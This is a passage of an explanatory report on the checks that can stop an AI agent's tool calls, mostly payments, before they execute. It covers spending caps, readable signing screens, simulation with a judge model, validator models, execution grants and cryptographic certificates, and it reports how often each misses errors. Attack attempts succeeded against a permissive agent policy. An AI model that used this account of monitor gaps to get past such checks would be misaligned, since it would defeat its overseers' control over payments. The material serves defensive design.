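Uncertain matches can instead go to a person. *Matchmaker* tested this by sending between 10% and 50% of fields to a simulated expert who always knew the answer. Accuracy rose more when the expert got the fields the model was least sure about than when the fields were picked at random. This wouldn't catch mistakes the model is confident about. Asking for help only when two searches disagree would also miss mistakes, because both searches can return the same wrong field.

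The researchers also found that many of *Matchmaker*'s wrong answers were close in meaning to the right ones, which they argue makes them easier to correct. It may also make them harder to notice, because a reviewer who would immediately question a match between `total` and `ccy` could easily approve one between `total` and an amount before tax.

Checking every match between large databases takes a long time. Experts spent about 500 hours labelling the matches between MIMIC-III and OMOP. But if a payment tool has only ten fields, a developer can reasonably check every match, whatever confidence score the matcher gives it. The developer should see the formula and a sample value with each pair, because matching `total` to `amount_minor` looks fine until a sample shows 50.00 dollars becoming 50 cents.

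## Which checks just before execution catch what remains?

An agent's tool call can pass type checking and schema matching and still contain a wrong value. Software or a person can still stop the call before it takes effect. Each of these final checks compares the call with something else, such as past payments, a spending limit, a predicted result or the principal's memory of the request. If that contains the same mistake, the call passes.

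### Range checks

Suppose a small company's account has only ever made payments of $20 to $400, and software holds any payment outside that range. The agent is supposed to pay $50. A hundredfold error turns this into $5,000 or 50 cents, and the software holds the payment. The range is narrow enough to catch a hundredfold error on any of the company's usual payments, but smaller errors often stay inside:

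| Error | Correct payments that the error leaves within $20–$400 |
|---|---|
| 100 times too large or too small | None |
| 10 times too small | $200 to $400 |
| 10 times too large | $20 to $40 |
| Yuan taken for US dollars (7 times too large) | $20 to about $57 |
| Canadian taken for US dollars (1.45 times too large) | $20 to about $276 |

A bill for 50 Canadian dollars, worth about US$34, would therefore go through as US$50.

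A separate range for each supplier would catch more errors. If a Canadian supplier's monthly bill has always been between 33 and 36 US dollars, a charge of 50 stands out. But a new supplier has no history on which to base a range, and a narrow range would also hold up correct payments, such as a bill with a late fee.

### Spending caps

A spending cap can be checked without any payment history. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed record of an agent's permissions that software checks before each tool call. The sample passport lists limits of 5000 per transaction and 25000 per day under the heading `USD`.

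If these are dollars, the rule denies any payment over $5,000. A hundredfold error on $50 produces exactly $5,000, so it passes. If the same error affected every bill, the agent could pay $25,000 for five $50 bills before reaching the daily cap. With a cap of *c* and an intended payment of *x*, the overpayment can't exceed *c* − *x*, which here is $4,950 per bill, or $24,750 for the day. Without the caps, the agent could have emptied the account, but even with them, all five payments are wrong. A cap also doesn't stop a payment that is too small.

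Other software may need to enforce the daily cap, because version 1.0 of the passport system evaluates each call separately, and rules that keep running totals are still in draft.

The cap and the payment can also be in different units, as with AP2's budget. In the sample refund policy, `amount` is just a number and the currency only has to be on a list, so the software can't distinguish cents from dollars.

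### Limiting the number of changes

A cap on amounts isn't always the tightest way to bound a loss. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies batches of payments whose recipients may change after the payer has approved them. In its example, an agent must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original and a replacement recipient for each payout and allows at most one replacement. Someone then decides to replace the recipient of the 12-unit payout, but the payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision.

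A cap on the total paid to replacements must be at least 12 units, or the correct plan would fail. But that cap also allows all three 4-unit payments to replacements. In the worst case, the agent pays 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of three wrong replacements, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the system instead allows only one payment to a replacement, the worst case is 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to one wrong replacement, or 16 in total.

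No system with the same information could do better without blocking an approved plan. Replacing only the second recipient was also an approved plan, and the payment system cannot detect that nobody chose it.

Zheng and colleagues prove a general version. If at most *q* of *n* payouts may change recipient and the amounts stay the same, limiting the number of replacements holds the worst loss to the sum of the 2*q* largest payouts. The improvement over a single cap on amounts is at most

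(*n* − 2*q*) / (2(*n* − *q*)),

when *n* is more than 2*q*. With four payouts and one change, that is a third, which the example reaches. The gain was smaller in their calculations with more varied amounts. In batches of 16 to 64 simulated payments, with a quarter of the recipients replaceable, the worst-case loss fell by 16% to 17%. In a set of existing payment scenarios with one allowed change, it fell by only 2.7%. If all the payouts are equal, the two limits perform the same.

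The proof assumes that an attacker controls the agent, so it also covers an honest agent that mixes up two versions of a payment list. It doesn't cover a misread amount. All amounts are in one currency's smallest unit, and whoever issues the batch must enter them correctly. If the issuer entered $12 as 12 cents, every approved plan would pay the wrong amount, and the formula would not count the error as a loss.

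### Readable confirmation

Another option is to ask the principal. Signing software is supposed to show the action that the signature will authorize, a principle known as "what you see is what you sign". Ethereum's typed-signing standard, EIP-712, lets wallets show labelled fields, but Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls this a step forward that isn't enough. A labelled amount can still be a raw integer, so a user who means to send 50 units of a token that has six decimal places may see 50000000.

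Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, propose a file with instructions for displaying each field. For a token transfer, a wallet would use it like this:

1. It confirms that the transaction's blockchain and contract address are among those listed in the file.
2. It finds the entry for the function, `transfer(address to,uint256 value)`.
3. The entry marks `value` as a token amount, so the wallet looks up the token's symbol and number of decimal places and turns 50000000 into 50 USDC.
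4. It replaces the recipient's address with a name, if a trusted source has one, and fills in the template "Send {value} to {to}".

If the agent had multiplied by 100 one extra time, the screen would show 5,000 USDC, which is much easier to notice than two extra zeros in 5000000000.

The wallet gets the number of decimal places from outside the signed transaction. If a token list gave 18 instead of 6, the same transfer would appear as a tiny fraction of a token. For durations and percentages, the file's author supplies this number, and the default is zero. If the author forgot to set it, a raw value of 15 that means 1.5 days would appear as 15 days. According to Ledger's *erc7730 standard*, a guide from a maker of hardware wallets, this kind of display never modifies the transaction. A mistake in the file would therefore leave the signed bytes unchanged, and the user would approve one value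 while the contract executed another.

Castillo and colleagues expect each application's developers to write its file, since they know best how the contract uses its fields. This should help catch interpretation errors, because the screen then shows how the receiving side will use the number. A confirmation screen for the clinic's refrigerator might not show this. If the agent's software built the screen from a schema that declared Celsius, the manager would see 5 °C and approve it, but the controller would apply 5 °F.

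*ERC-7730* was still a draft in November 2026, although the blockchain research publisher Four Pillars reports that the Ethereum Foundation launched the standard in May. It works with existing contracts, but only if somebody volunteers to write the files. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* calls extending the system to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets "non-trivial".

### Do people read the screen?

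Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users, about how they handle signing requests. They checked the amount most often (78%), followed by the recipient (71%). Few looked at the network or the expiry time. These habits give users a fairly good chance of noticing scale errors, which show up in the amount, but a lower chance of noticing errors in other fields.

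People's actions may differ from what they report. In a second study, 30 participants decided whether to sign requests on simulated signing screens. Fourteen signed an ordinary login request, and 12 signed a phishing request. Thirteen let an application spend a limited amount, and 12 let one spend without limit, even though participants rated the unlimited request as riskier.

Qin and Duan then tested a redesigned screen with 128 people. Half saw a copy of a standard wallet screen, and half saw the redesign, which added a plain-language summary and color-coded risk warnings. The second group was better at identifying risky requests and reported less mental effort. Because the redesign added both features together, the experiment can't show how much the plain language helped by itself. Nobody had real money at stake, and each person judged only six requests.

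None of the six tasks involved an honestly misread amount. Such a request would often carry no red warning, because nothing about the recipient or the permission looks suspicious. The tasks also did not test whether people would notice US dollars in place of Canadian dollars on a clear screen. That error seems harder to spot than two extra zeros.

### Running the action on a copy

If a screen shows only the inputs, the user has to work out what will happen. In the forum thread *EIP-7730*, a participant argues that users can't really understand a contract's code but can usually understand its outcome, such as which balances changed. The participant proposes showing simulated outcomes on the wallet's own screen.

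Software can also compare the outcome with the principal's intent automatically. It runs the call on a copy of the receiving system, records what changed and checks the change against a statement of what should happen. Suppose the principal wants to pay $50 and the agent sends 50 to a tool that counts cents. On the copy, the balance falls by 50 cents. The result of the check depends on who stated the intent and in what units:

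| Statement of intent | Written by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay the $50.00 invoice" | Principal | Mismatch, so the software stops the payment |
| "Pay 50" | Principal | Unclear until someone supplies the unit |
| "Pay 50 cents" | Agent, after misreading the request | Match, so the wrong payment goes ahead |
| A signed limit of 0 to 20,000 cents | Agent, with the principal's approval | Match, so the wrong payment goes ahead |

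The statement should therefore come from the principal's own words, with the unit attached before the agent reads the tool's schema. The predicted change needs a unit too. A simulator may report a token balance as a raw number of atomic units, and if the comparison program converts it with the agent's mistaken factor, the prediction will match the statement and the check will miss the error.

The software can reveal an interpretation error if it uses a copy of the real system with the same settings. An imitation based on the tool's description won't reveal the error, because it follows the description even where the real system doesn't.

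Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built an imitation of this second kind. A language model generates each tool's reply from the tool's schema and a running summary of earlier calls. The model is instructed to report success for any change that doesn't contradict an earlier reply. A simulated refrigerator with a Celsius schema would accept 5 and report 5 °C, whatever the real controller does. The researchers describe Gecko as less suitable for tools that depend on hidden data or an exact current state, such as airline reservations. For those, they suggest using the real tools for lookups and simulating only the calls that change something.

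Gecko uses a model to turn the user's request into a short checklist, which serves as the statement of intent. A judge model then decides whether the simulated result satisfies every item. If it doesn't, the agent gets the reasons and tries again. The judge has instructions to recalculate any numbers instead of trusting the agent's arithmetic.

To measure the judge's accuracy, the researchers showed it attempts by GPT-4o at tasks with known outcomes:

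| | Successful attempts judged successful | Failed attempts judged failed |
|---|---|---|
| With the real tools | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| With simulated tools | 91.3% | 87.5% |

The judge approved one in eight failed attempts either way, and simulation mainly added false alarms.

Gecko still raised GPT-4o's success rate on one set of multi-step tasks from 61% to 72%. Removing the judge's comparison of the result with the request cut the rate to 61.5%, while removing the checks on individual arguments cut it only to 70.5%. Newer models improved too, with GPT-5.5 rising from 75.6% to 81.1% on the wider benchmark.

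These gains come from better plans, not from blocking bad calls. If every simulated attempt fails, the agent uses the real tools anyway, without a plan to follow. That makes sense for a benchmark, where doing nothing also counts as failure, but a company using a similar system for payments would want it to stop and ask.

### Asking a second model

Before it simulates a call, Gecko checks the arguments in two steps. Ordinary code first compares them with the schema. Then a language model looks for values that have the right type but conflict with the description. For example, a stock-price tool asks for a ticker symbol, and the agent sends "Apple Inc." instead of "AAPL".

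In tests of this role, GPT-4o caught 71% of semantic errors, GPT-4.1-nano caught 69% and Qwen-2.5-7B caught 63%. All three models accepted every correct argument. The results don't separate unit errors from other semantic errors.

The validator's instructions include "If uncertain about validity, default to considering the argument valid," which probably explains both the perfect acceptance rate and some of the misses. An amount of 50 is plausible in a field that takes cents, so the validator has little basis for rejecting it unless it also considers what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues list the user's task among the validator's inputs, but the printed instructions cover only whether the arguments fit their schemas.

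Two other instructions would affect whether the validator catches misreadings. Under the first, it should use common sense about ranges, for example that an interest rate lies between 0 and 1. That would catch an agent that wrote 5 for 5% when the tool expected 0.05. Under the second, if a description gives examples, the validator should accept any other value of the same category. Models in the *SilentProbe* experiment sent department names such as `security` after seeing only the example `executive`. The validator would probably have approved those names, although the server didn't accept them.

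A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake. If two checks each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, only 9% of errors get past both. But if both models assume that `amount` is in dollars, they will miss the same errors. In most of Gecko's tests, the same model planned the calls and judged the results.

### Authorizing one exact action

Several proposals from 2026 add a final check between the agent's call and its execution. Uchibeke's passport system uses a hook, which is code that runs automatically before every tool call. The hook compares the call with fixed rules about tools, recipients, currencies and amounts, then allows or denies it. No language model takes part in the decision, so a persuasive message to the agent can't change it.

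Uchibeke says the system doesn't defend against permitted actions with unintended effects, which include most accidental misreadings. For example, a payment of 50 cents instead of $50 is still permitted if it goes to an approved supplier, in an approved currency and under the limit. The design includes a third outcome, referring the call to a person, but the reference software doesn't implement it yet.

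*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties permission to one exact action. The agent must first fill in every detail of the call. Software then checks the call against a structured record of the intent, two layers of policy and any required evidence. If the call passes, the software issues an execution grant that works once and only for that call. Before the action runs, the software checks that the grant is still valid.

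This check catches a value that changes after approval. If the grant is for 5000 cents and the agent sends 500000, the request doesn't match the grant. The check also prevents a repeated request from using the same grant twice, although an agent that asked for a new grant might still get one. As Wu and colleagues state, none of this shows that the recorded intent is what the person meant.

Unlike Gecko, their software denies an action if required evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. To guard against unit errors, a company could require evidence that somebody had confirmed the payment tool's unit. Agents would then be unable to pay through many existing tools until somebody had checked them.

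Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a proof that its action satisfies a formal policy. The policy becomes a polynomial that equals zero when the policy is satisfied and is positive otherwise. An equation *t* = *u* becomes (*t* − *u*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a policy requires an amount *a* of 5,000 cents and a currency *c* of 840, the numeric code for US dollars. It becomes

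(*a* − 5000)² + (*c* − 840)².

A correct payment gives 0. If the agent writes 50, the result is 4,950² = 24,502,500. If it writes 5000 with the code for Canadian dollars, 124, the result is 716² = 512,656. Neither payment could get a valid certificate. But if whoever wrote the policy also thought in dollars and wrote 50, the wrong payment gives 0 and gets a valid certificate. Gabbay writes that mathematics, logic and cryptography alone can't close the gap between a formal policy and what people need from it.

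The evidence for these proposals differs in kind:

| Proposal | Proved | Tested | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passport (Uchibeke) | The same inputs always give the same decision, and a missing policy means denial (outline of a proof) | 879 attack attempts failed against the strictest policy | The agent's software always runs the hook, and the limits are right |
| Execution grant (Wu and colleagues) | No machine-checked proof | 49 scripted checks gave the specified results; in 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one action | The recorded intent is right, and no other route to the action exists |
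| Certificate of validity (Gabbay) | The polynomial is zero exactly when the formula is true | No tests or measurements of cost | The formula expresses the right policy, and the software that translates it has no bugs |
| Limit on replacements (Zheng and colleagues) | No other rule with the same information has a lower worst-case loss | Calculations on simulated and constructed payments; one local test with wallet software | The approved payments are right, and the payment system and its records are trustworthy |

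In the passport test, the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would have blocked legitimate payments as well. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. The comparison shows that the rules hold when someone tries to persuade the agent to bypass them, which matters for security, but it doesn't show how well realistic rules separate right payments from wrong ones. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the reference software.

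All four proposals rely on someone having already written down the right values. They can preserve a correct intention until execution, but they don't catch a unit error in the limit, the record, the formula or the approved list.

### What the checks cost

Checking fixed rules is faster than running a simulation. The passport system took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide, not counting the network connection. Gecko, which uses simulation, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on simple tasks from 92.25% to 96.5% with up to three retries, but the average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from 1.0 to 2.6 cents. An extra ten seconds hardly matters when an agent pays a supplier's invoice, especially if nobody can reverse the payment, but it would matter when an agent trades shares.

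False alarms are probably a bigger problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month and 10 of them have the wrong meaning. A check that flags all 10 and just 1% of the correct payments produces about 110 alarms, and one in eleven is real. A check with the error rates of Gecko's judge would catch about 9 of the 10 errors but produce about 880 alarms, only one in a hundred of them real. Gecko's rates come from other kinds of tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to any check for a rare error.

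A person has to review the flagged payments, and if 99 are correct for every wrong one, the reviewer will soon start approving them by habit, much as Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click. Asking someone to confirm all 10,000 payments would be worse.

It makes more sense to run the fixed checks on every payment but ask a person to confirm only those that are far outside the supplier's usual range, can't be reversed or are the first through a new tool. A specific question should also help, because "Pay $5,000 to a supplier you usually pay $50?" shows a tired person the discrepancy that "Confirm payment?" leaves out.
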